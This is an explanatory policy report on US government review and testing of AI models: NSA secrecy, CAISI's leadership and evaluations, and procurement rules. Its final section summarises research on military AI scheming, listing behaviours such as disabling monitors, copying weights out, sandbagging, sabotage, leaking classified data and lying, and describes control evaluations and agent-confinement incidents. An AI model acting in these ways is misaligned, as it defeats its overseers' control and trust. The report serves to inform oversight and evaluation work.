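However, the NSA also wants models for its own work, and ExecutiveGov linked Kosiba's remark to a plan to acquire AI faster. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) reports that David Imbordino, the head of the agency's cybersecurity directorate, said in September that it was looking at how AI could help it sift far more of the data it collects. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026), a summary of that newspaper's anonymously sourced report, states that about six Anthropic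 engineers were working at the agency by June to apply Mythos to intelligence work. Whether the agency used Mythos for offensive missions remained unconfirmed.

A low threshold would give the NSA more models a month early, but none of this proves that its director will choose a threshold to suit the agency.

### How much has to be secret

Organisations that agree on little else objected to the secrecy. Twenty-eight of them wrote to Trump on September 9, asking him to publish the framework's standards and requirements and explain how the process works. The signatories included the Center for Democracy and Technology, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Public Citizen on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that he might have to withhold some portions. They also worried about competition, because the largest developers had seen rules that smaller and open-source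 labs had not.

Five Democratic senators had already sent the administration nine questions on August 3, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026). They asked which agencies decide what, under which laws, whether independent experts could help with the benchmarking, and how a company could contest a decision. They were also concerned that customers who can't predict when Washington will restrict an American model may decide that a Chinese one is safer to build on.

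The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. Hickok, though a critic of the order, granted that classification prevents adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A foreign intelligence service that read the test would learn which flaws the NSA knows about, and could guess from the omissions which ones it doesn't. A columnist at Semafor argued more frankly that the government gets a head start on offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. He also suspected that the government didn't yet have much of a process to keep secret.

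These arguments don't justify hiding the procedure. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none "to hide how the program works". Knowing how long a review can last or where a developer can appeal would give an adversary no obvious advantage. Officials also justify the secrecy by saying the document is still evolving, but that reason is even weaker because American agencies routinely publish draft rules for comment.

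The threshold is more difficult. De Mooy pointed out that for decades the government published technical limits for export controls, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could work out their obligations in advance. But skill at hacking can't be measured exactly, as the length of a key can. The obvious substitute is the amount of computation used to train a model, but De Mooy acknowledged that this is only a rough screen, which developers can stay under while still improving what a model can do. An exact public threshold might also tempt a developer to make a model score just below it. The White House could still describe the kinds of capability that lead to a review without revealing much.

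Roughly 100 organisations had approved access as trusted partners by early August, according to De Mooy, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. A bank with a month's early access can repair its systems before criminals can use the same model, which leaves it better off than competitors without access. There is a decent reason to keep the partners' names secret, since thieves could use a list to work out where to look for an unreleased model. That reason doesn't justify withholding the criteria, which would help a hospital or a small software project decide whether to apply.

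Section 3 of the order doesn't require reports to Congress or anyone else, not even the yearly reports to the president that Biden had wanted. Hickok noted that it also gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The intelligence committees can still question the NSA behind closed doors, but the Mythos affair is not an encouraging example. A senator repeated what the director had told him, an unnamed official said the senator had got it wrong, and the public had no way to check.

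Many people doubt that taking part is voluntary, though defenders of the order can reply that a company may decline. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order set up an involuntary system of preapproval, and cites the restrictions on Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches much the same conclusion from the left. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the government's approach "opaque, almost vibes-based".

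Both restrictions came before the framework was complete, so they are evidence of how willing the administration is to pressure developers, not of how the framework operates. Developers would still be foolish to ignore them. The Congressional Research Service had the opposite concern, that major developers might decline to take part and leave gaps in coverage. Pressure and gaps in coverage could both occur. A large company with a lot to lose in Washington may feel it has no choice but to take part, while a small lab that nobody briefed may never get in touch.

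### The lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It asked the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, then sued all four on September 1 in the federal court in Washington.

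In a motion filed the same day, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to order the agencies to finish their search by September 15 and hand over the records by September 30, with an index justifying anything they withheld. The group wanted the records quickly because developers release new models every few weeks or months. By the time an ordinary lawsuit ended, several more might have gone through a process whose rules the public had never seen. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, published on the group's website, Allen (2026) wrote that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release their products. The order gives it no such power, though Anthropic could reasonably have thought so in June.

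The group later narrowed its request to the framework's text, the documents identifying trusted partners, the legal authority for the arrangements, and the terms on which AI companies joined GOLD EAGLE. The White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws, in July under another part of the order.

On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and was withholding every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a little-known news site, summarises the government's letter and index. The index lists:

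- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24, which the government identified as its record on legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI labs, nearly all of them emails, naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The messages run from June 25 to September 17, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before the date on the framework. The government said the partners' names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is in the White House, not at the NSA. If partners are normally selected this way, an organisation's best route to early access is to be a developer's customer already.

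One of the government's grounds for withholding the framework is an exemption for national security secrets, which applies only to properly classified information, but the White House official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps the official was mistaken, or somebody classified some or all of it later. The government's other grounds include a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and the privilege that protects internal deliberations. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, told The Daily Signal that the agencies involved had no executive privilege to claim.

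Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by November 6. Even if Protect Democracy won completely, the threshold would stay secret, because the group did not ask for the threshold or the benchmark and did not sue the NSA.

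## Who directs the US civilian testing centre, and what it publishes

The NSA's benchmark is classified, so outsiders are most likely to find the results of US government tests of AI models at the civilian centre at NIST. The White House took a growing role in running the centre during 2026, and in June its officials told the centre to stop publishing assessments of models. The centre published two more in July, both of Chinese models. It had published very little about unreleased American models even before the White House became involved.

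### Three directors in four months

Formally, the centre's director reports to the director of NIST, who reports to the secretary of commerce, Howard Lutnick. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of the centre, then called CAISI, but held the post for only four days. The White House asked him to resign, and some officials thought its feud with Anthropic was the reason, according to a Wall Street Journal story that the Hindustan Times carried.

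Chris Fall replaced Burns and left in July, after about three months. Ro Khanna (2026), the top Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about the departures on August 13. He said in one paragraph that Fall had resigned and in another, citing press reports, that the White House had ousted him. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became the centre's acting director. NIST's head was still doing both jobs on November 8, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The centre therefore had no director whose only job was to run it and argue for it.

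By then the White House had acquired a direct role in managing the centre. On October 12 CNA summarised a report by The Information, a technology news site, that cited a senior Commerce Department official. The official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage the centre. Burns lost his job around that time.

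The Information also reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the move was needed because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Commerce Department and the White House each gave an account that suits them, with Commerce saying Lutnick shared control willingly and the White House saying a problem with Commerce had to be fixed.

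In November two former government officials told AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be the same arrangement or a looser one. If the arrangement is informal, Lutnick remains responsible for the centre while people in the White House direct its staff. A congressional committee trying to find out who had blocked a report could then struggle to work out whom to question.

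Cairncross already advises the NSA's director under Executive Order 14409. If he also manages the centre, he will be in the particularly awkward position of having authority over the civilian body best placed to notice when the classified process has misjudged a model.

### The halt in June

The Journal reported in June that officials including Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented the executive order. In May, White House officials had also made it take down the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies.

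AP's account mentions August only as the month when Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. That date is slightly late, since Senator Budd's office had published his letter about the halt in June.

The halt wasn't complete either. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8 and published it on July 17. On July 23 it published its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute, which the two centres updated on August 12. The instruction may have had an exception for Chinese models, or somebody may have lifted it for a few weeks.

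Kimi K3 appears to be the last model for which the centre had published an assessment by late November. AP reported on November 8 that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is too broad, because the centre helped publish a chemistry benchmark and guidance on incidents in October. But the original reason for the halt, that the centre was implementing the order, had become hard to believe by then. The White House said in early August that the framework for developers was complete, so implementing the order should no longer have required the centre to withhold much.

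Officials have publicly explained little of this. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal in June that the entire administration was "working closely together". In November, the White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. Khanna asked Lutnick to justify, by September 1, the removal of the directors, the deletion of the announcement and the blocking of the reports. Lutnick does not appear to have replied publicly.

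Khanna also complained that CAISI had left censorship out of its May 1, 2026 report on a newer DeepSeek model. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results as appropriate. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, listed censorship among its main findings. The June instruction cannot explain the later omission, which came a month before the executive order and before the wider halt. The decision to leave censorship out may have been made for different reasons.

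### Two assessments of Chinese models

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April and published the results on May 1. It used nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The main finding was that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models.

CAISI got from nine sets of scores to a number of months with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. If many students answer many questions, a statistician can estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. CAISI treated models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

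*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(δ − θ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and the chance rises towards 100% as its ability exceeds the difficulty by more. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, give or take 28, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With a lead of 460 points, GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

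CAISI then found that the American model V4 Pro most resembled was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched models only two months old. DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models did perform similarly on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but V4 Pro fell behind on others, especially those whose questions DeepSeek could not have seen. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't have picked them because V4 Pro did badly on them.

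CAISI also took the sensible precautions of running the model with the settings DeepSeek recommended and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its own set-up for mistakes. There are still reasons to be cautious about the eight-month figure. The method assumes that one underlying ability accounts for success at both algebra and hacking, but V4 Pro solved 97% of the problems on one mathematics test and only an estimated 32% of the hacking challenges. CAISI also weighted the five fields equally, which is reasonable, but other weightings would be too.

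In the report, CAISI compared V4 Pro's costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it judged similar enough in both ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. In September 2025 CAISI had found that DeepSeek's models lagged on cost. CAISI has a duty to promote American technology, so publishing a result less favourable to American companies is a point in its favour.

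CAISI used the same statistical method for GLM-5.2 in July, with 15 benchmarks and 35 models in the overall comparison. GLM-5.2's overall abilities were close to those of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. In a separate calculation for hacking, GLM-5.2 was close to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

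The scores that CAISI published with the GLM-5.2 assessment show why the choice of benchmark matters so much. All are percentages.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 90.4 | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing real software | 73.6 | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
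| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 43.8 | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: hacking challenges | 32 (estimated) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

The Chinese and American models score nearly the same on the public science questions, but Mythos Preview scores almost twice as high as GLM-5.2 on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private.

CAISI also tested whether attackers could hijack GLM-5.2 while it worked with emails, calendars and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. An automated system that kept generating new attacks needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against the other open-weight models, but fewer than against the American ones.

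In the misuse tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that had no malicious wording. Its safeguards seem to respond more to a request's wording than to what the result could be used for. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI pointed out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals entirely, so even the good results give limited reassurance.

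### What it has published about American models

The centre has published little about its tests of unreleased American models. NIST's list of the centre's news items up to June 2026 includes two on pre-deployment tests that the centre, under its original name, conducted with its British counterpart. All the later evaluations of individual developers' models on the list are of Chinese models. CAISI also published its November 2025 evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Most of the 40-odd evaluations it had completed by May 2026 have probably never been published, though one report can cover several.

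The confidentiality terms in the agreements with American developers and Lutnick's instruction that CAISI assess adversaries' systems are enough to explain this pattern without a political motive. Still, Americans can read less about the models their government sees early than about those it sees at the same time as everyone else.

Some results for American models are published as points of comparison. The July scores for Mythos Preview are the most interesting, because that model was not on general release. In their Kimi K3 assessment six days later, UK AISI and CAISI reported that "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" gained full control of the target on an average of 20 of 41 exploit tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on none. But they didn't name the American models, so readers can't tell how old those models were or whether the public could use them.

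Developers sometimes publish outside testers' findings in the system cards that accompany new models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found less, asked for less credit, or found things that the companies preferred not to mention.

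The centre has been more open about methods. NIST has published the centre's papers on the statistics of AI evaluation and on the difficulty of monitoring models after release. A post on the centre's research blog, which NIST dates to December, covers how models cheat on tests and how software can search transcripts for the cheating. This work helps other testers, but it doesn't show whether a particular new model is dangerous.

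### Money and staff

Transformer put the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund to be spent over two years. The loan explains why Transformer reported that the British institute had almost six times as much money as the centre, while AP reported eight times as much. Transformer also reported that the British institute had more than three times the staff, but gave no headcount for either.

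CAISI's staff are well regarded. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. However, AP reported that the centre had lost people, and each departure hurts a small office more.

OpenAI has publicly asked for the centre to have more money and responsibility, which is some evidence that developers respect its technical work. But a company may also prefer a tester that keeps results confidential and cannot stop a release, so OpenAI's support is not an independent endorsement.

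### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's AI policy and recommend how to oversee the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) names three other leaders: Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of the named leaders is from the Commerce Department, although it houses the government's main civilian testers.

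Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told AP that appointing Clayton and Michael framed model safety as a national security matter needing secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's presence somewhat weakens this argument, because his agency protects consumers. But the man in charge runs the intelligence community and has no obvious need for public test results.

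The force has 120 days to submit its recommendations, according to MeriTalk (2026). If the count began with the announcement, they are due by February 1, 2027. On October 17 Clayton said that a central priority was how companies report incidents, and that the force was considering making reports mandatory. He cited a case in which Anthropic's AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. In early November the White House told AP that Trump had formally established the force and commissioned a report on AI's risks from his council of science advisers.

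### Guidance written with the NSA

The centre, renamed CAISSI by October, still cooperates with the security agencies. On October 16 NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that arise while companies train or test AI agents. An article in the National Law Review (2026) by a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green describes the guidance.

The agencies defined a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator has set. An agent breaking out of a test environment and into another company's computers would qualify, unless it did so because a hacker had fed it hidden instructions, since the agencies count that as following instructions.

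They advised developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their confinement. After an incident, a developer should shut down the agent and pause similar ones. Before restarting them, it should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. Developers should file any legally required reports, then voluntarily send further details to CAISI and the NSA's AI security centre.

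The guidance shows that the civilian and intelligence testers can agree on a public document, though general advice was an easier subject than a model assessment because it reveals no company's results or secret exploits. The guidance may also give CAISI a new source of information about American models, which it would share with the NSA from the start.

### Coordination or control

AP found people who thought that moving the centre closer to Trump could bring it more attention and perhaps more money. The events of June 2026 give their case some support. The Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But according to Transformer, the outcome depended on a struggle for influence among people close to the president, and the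 centre's evaluations had little effect. They might have had more effect if the centre had been based in the White House.

This argument has limits. Fall took part in technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, so the government did have access to the centre's expertise. As Transformer pointed out, no official or company had a legal duty to heed it, which a shorter reporting line wouldn't change.

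Critics worry that the White House might alter the centre's findings or play them down to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result, and the reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 praise Chinese models enough to suggest that the testers reported what they found. The centre was never very far from politics, since the president can dismiss Lutnick, and his department exists partly to help American business.

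Even so, the critics have the stronger argument on publication. Kratsios and Cairncross could receive every result the day it was ready without having any say over what the public sees. The White House has instead removed a director and stopped reports, and neither step obviously improves coordination. The centre's independence from the White House matters most for unreleased American models. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and check many of CAISI's scores, but only people chosen by the developer can check results for an unreleased model. Everyone else has to trust the centre, which is harder when its staff take instructions from officials who have already told it to keep quiet.

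## Testing models before the US government buys them

In March 2026, CAISI agreed to help federal agencies test models they might buy, three months before White House officials told it to stop publishing its assessments. A buyer's test is narrower than a safety test because it checks only whether a model does a particular job well enough. The rules for such purchases come mainly from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending. They cover civilian agencies and the Pentagon's ordinary office systems. OMB exempted national security systems, and it exempted intelligence agencies from its main memorandum on buying AI.

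### The rules for buyers

OMB issued three memoranda on AI in 2025. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, added a contract clause in 2026.

| Rules | Apply from | Subject | What they require or allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | April 2025 | Agencies' use of AI | Impact assessments, human oversight and appeals for "high-impact" uses |
| M-25-22 | Bids invited from September 30, 2025 | Buying AI | Agencies test products before and after purchase |
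| M-26-04 | December 11, 2025 | Buying language models | Sellers supply documents on truthfulness and political neutrality |
| GSA clause | October 19, 2026 | GSA contracts for language models that handle government data | The government may run its own automated tests |

The White House wanted the first two memoranda to speed up purchases as well as control them. Its announcement (White House, 2025) quoted Greg Barbaccia, of the federal chief information officer's office, who blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

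Imagine a benefits agency that wants a language model to summarise disability claims, and a company that offers it one named Wren. Under M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The agency assembles a team with expertise in purchasing, computer security, privacy and civil rights. The team makes a first judgement of whether the use is high-impact, which means that the model's output is the primary basis for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, someone's safety, civil rights or access to a job or programme.
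2. The agency asks companies to demonstrate their models on work that resembles its own.
3. It invites bids and asks for documents about each model.
4. It tests the models on offer "to the greatest extent practicable" before it chooses one.
5. It signs a contract that lets it test Wren again regularly, perhaps every three months. For its own tests it must define the test data, which should resemble real claims and stay hidden from the company.
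6. An official authorises the agency to run the system, mainly on grounds of information security.

The rule about hidden data is good, and CAISI keeps some of its own tests private for the same reason. But OMB also lets an agency leave the testing to the company if the agency watches closely and gets results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. Agencies without their own evaluators will be tempted to choose that option.

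Much also depends on the team's judgement in the first step. The use is probably high-impact if claims examiners decide cases from Wren's summaries, but probably not if they still read the whole file. An outsider can't easily tell how carefully they read. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). That may be right if a person makes the real decision, but OMB listed access to employment among the things that can make a use high-impact.

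Agencies must publish a list of their AI uses at least once a year, as well as their risk determinations and any waivers from the minimum practices, with reasons, as the National Law Review explained. Contracts must not stop an agency from disclosing a seller's test results internally, but M-25-22 doesn't require anyone to publish them, so a claimant could learn that the agency uses Wren without ever learning how often it gets a summary wrong.

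### Truthfulness and neutrality

The third memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), carries out Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI". In it, OMB set two principles for language models. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and admits uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it doesn't slant its answers towards a dogma, and its developer doesn't build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

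OMB relies mostly on paperwork to check this. A seller must provide the developer's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, user guides, and a way to report answers that break the principles. For a more sensitive use, such as a chatbot that answers the public, an agency may also ask for the seller's own bias tests, such as comparing the model's answers to pairs of prompts on political subjects. If the seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

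Agencies often buy a model from a reseller that knows little about how the developer trained it. OMB acknowledged this and told agencies to allow for it. It also told them to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. These concessions are sensible, but they leave agencies relying on the developer's own documents about a quality that nobody knows how to measure very well.

M-26-04 expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB extends it. Agencies were still putting it into practice in 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) explained it to its buyers in May, and the Pentagon issued templates for it in October. Crowell & Moring's *OMB Issues New Policy On Federal IT Transparency And Acquisition Oversight* (2026) describes OMB's newer memorandum on technology contracts, M-26-10, which covers spending, prices and the oversight of IT projects and doesn't replace the AI rules.

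GSA's clause, which the agency had to revise twice, gives the government stronger rights. The final version lets the government run automated assessments of a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and suspend the model's use at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. A contractor has seven days to tell the government about a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful. The first draft, in March 2026, banned AI components that foreign companies made or controlled, but GSA dropped the ban in June after industry objected, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

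A company that wants to sell a model to GSA accepts testing as a condition of the contract. CAISI has no comparable right because its agreements with developers are voluntary, so a company that only wants to release a model can refuse CAISI's tests. However, GSA's right covers only the models it buys, and the most it can do about a bad result is stop the government from using the model.

The phrase "unsolicited ideological content" is the part of the clause most open to abuse. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but didn't know what the phrase meant. She worried that officials could use it to reject a model for content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought the final clause left less room for political pressure than the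 drafts had, since GSA had cut most of the language about unbiased AI principles and asked contractors only for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. He seems right, but testers still have nothing to check ideological content against, as they do when they check a summary of a medical file against the file itself.

### USAi and the agreement with the centre

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the schedule from which agencies buy at negotiated prices. OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking the government's standard security approval for cloud services. That approval often takes a long time, so they had been offering their models to agencies through cloud platforms such as Microsoft's and Amazon's, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide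 use*.

That year GSA also launched USAi, a secure platform where federal employees can try different models for chatting, writing code and summarising documents. GSA wanted staff to use it to explore models before deciding what to buy, and included a set of evaluation tools. GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* reported that access was free at first, but that by 2026 GSA planned to charge for it.

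A week of trying out a chatbot can easily miss its rarer mistakes, and GSA asked CAISI for help with more systematic testing. The two signed a memorandum of understanding, announced on March 18, 2026, and divided the work as follows.

CAISI supplies tools and advice, and helps GSA choose benchmarks and interpret the scores. Together they write guidelines and checklists that other agencies can use.

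CAISI and GSA test models' performance, security and functionality in the work that USAi's users do, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). They also planned tools to help agencies check a model's performance after adopting it. Neither body mentioned tests for dangerous capabilities such as hacking or weapons design.

**Decisions.** Agencies still decide what to buy. Neither announcement gives CAISI a veto.

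GSA and NIST promised guidelines and checklists but didn't mention publishing scores for individual models. Companies that lose a bid might want to see those scores, and so might people whose claims a model summarises.

It's less clear who runs the tests. GSA described CAISI in its press release as helping to conduct hands-on tests, whereas MeriTalk reported that CAISI would conduct them itself. If CAISI writes a method and GSA's staff apply it, GSA is responsible for the score. But if CAISI's own staff test Wren and the benefits agency buys it, the government's safety testers have in effect vouched for a product.

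OMB's memo M-25-22 covers testing AI for a particular agency's purpose, but not developing test methods for general use. CAISI's work falls outside the memo as long as CAISI only develops methods.

### Defence and intelligence buyers

The Pentagon instead buys many of its most advanced models through "other transaction" agreements, whose terms it can negotiate almost from scratch. In June and July 2025 it used these agreements to hire OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop prototypes. GovWin reported that it later made an agreement with eight vendors for AI in classified settings.

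Several bodies share the testing. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which had that name until November 2026, writes guidance on evaluating AI. In 2024 it advised testers to measure how much confidence users should have in a model's answers. The armed services have their own testers, who work in two stages. Developmental testing checks a system under controlled conditions while it is still being developed. In operational testing, the intended users try the system in realistic conditions, and the Pentagon's operational test office oversees this stage for major weapons. The Test and Evaluation Master Plan sets the tests and thresholds beforehand.

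Two of the Pentagon's principles for AI matter most to these testers. A system must be reliable, meaning it consistently does its job and avoids doing anything undesirable. It must also be governable, meaning people can switch it off if it starts behaving in ways they didn't intend.

The civilian rules on neutrality also apply to the Pentagon. Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) reports that on October 20, 2026, John Tenaglia, who heads the Pentagon's contracting policy, sent buyers across the armed forces guidance on Trump's two principles. It came with three templates: a form for choosing what a seller must disclose, wording for invitations to bid and wording for contracts. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) reports that Tenaglia said compliance was mandatory. OMB's own memorandum only encourages agencies to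 apply the principles to national security systems, and it was unclear how the Pentagon would treat those systems. In either case, a seller could complete all the paperwork without showing that its model works in military settings, such as on a ship.

The White House had asked for standards closer to that problem in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It told the Pentagon, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, NIST and CAISI to refine the Pentagon's guidance on responsible AI and to publish an assurance standard for the intelligence agencies. Assurance means evidence that a system will do what its users need and nothing they would regret. CAISI, a civilian centre, would therefore help write the tests that the military and intelligence agencies use to judge their own AI.

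In his June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, Trump instead urged national security agencies to adopt AI faster, form closer partnerships with AI companies, and guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). He gave the centre no part in standardising test methods, though the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence can still ask for its help. The officials responsible for the methods lead organisations with an interest in using the models.

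Military services have a decent reason to hurry. Developers replace their models every few months, so a service that spends a year on testing may approve a model that its developer no longer supports. Soldiers who wait too long for an approved tool may also start using an unapproved one. Skipping operational testing would solve neither problem, though. To move faster, a service would need tests it can repeat cheaply for each new version.

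### What a test for a military mission would have to cover

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, described what such tests might look like in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025). The paper focuses on scheming, in which a model pursues a goal its developers or users didn't intend while hiding that goal or its own abilities.

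Pistillo and Stix wanted testers to look for at least eight behaviours: disabling the software that monitors the model, copying its own weights to another computer, doing badly on a test on purpose, sabotaging a task, secretly passing information to outsiders, cheating on the measure its testers use, gaining access to a tool it isn't supposed to have, and lying. Secretly passing on information is a particular worry for a defence department, because a model might judge that its user was doing something wrong and send classified material to the press, or to employees of the developer who have no security clearance.

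They proposed this sequence:

1. Before testing starts, the agency decides what rate of failure it will accept. The rate could be zero for a use such as warfighting.
2. Testers look for scheming under controlled conditions.
3. If the model does well enough, they try it on real but undemanding work, such as processing unclassified documents, and move gradually to work with higher stakes.
4. If it does something suspicious, they take that situation back to the laboratory and run it thousands of times to find out what the model might have done next.

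Confirming that a model rarely lies takes a lot of testing. Suppose an agency will accept at most one lie per 1,000 tasks. A model that lies exactly that often has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a lie (0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05). The testers would therefore need about 3,000 tasks with no lies to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher. They would also have to assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as in service, which is doubtful because models are getting better at recognising tests.

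As a partial answer to this problem, Pistillo and Stix proposed testing the restraints as well as the model. In a control evaluation, testers assume that the model can't be trusted and find out whether monitoring, limits on access and human approval would stop it from doing harm. Human experts play the part of the model and try to get past the restraints. The result is informative only if the experts are at least as good at getting past them as the model would be, and if the restraints work as well in use as they did in the test. Control evaluations seem the more useful half of the proposal, because they don't require anyone to work out what a model is really aiming at.

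The Pentagon could write all this into its prototype agreements. An official has to confirm that a prototype has met its "success metrics" before the Pentagon can treat it as complete, and a completed prototype can lead to a production contract. If the metrics included a maximum rate of scheming, the Pentagon would have grounds to refuse that contract for a model that exceeded it. But the Pentagon would still choose the metrics, judge the results and use the model. Outsiders would be unlikely to catch a mistake, because a model made for the Pentagon may never be released publicly.

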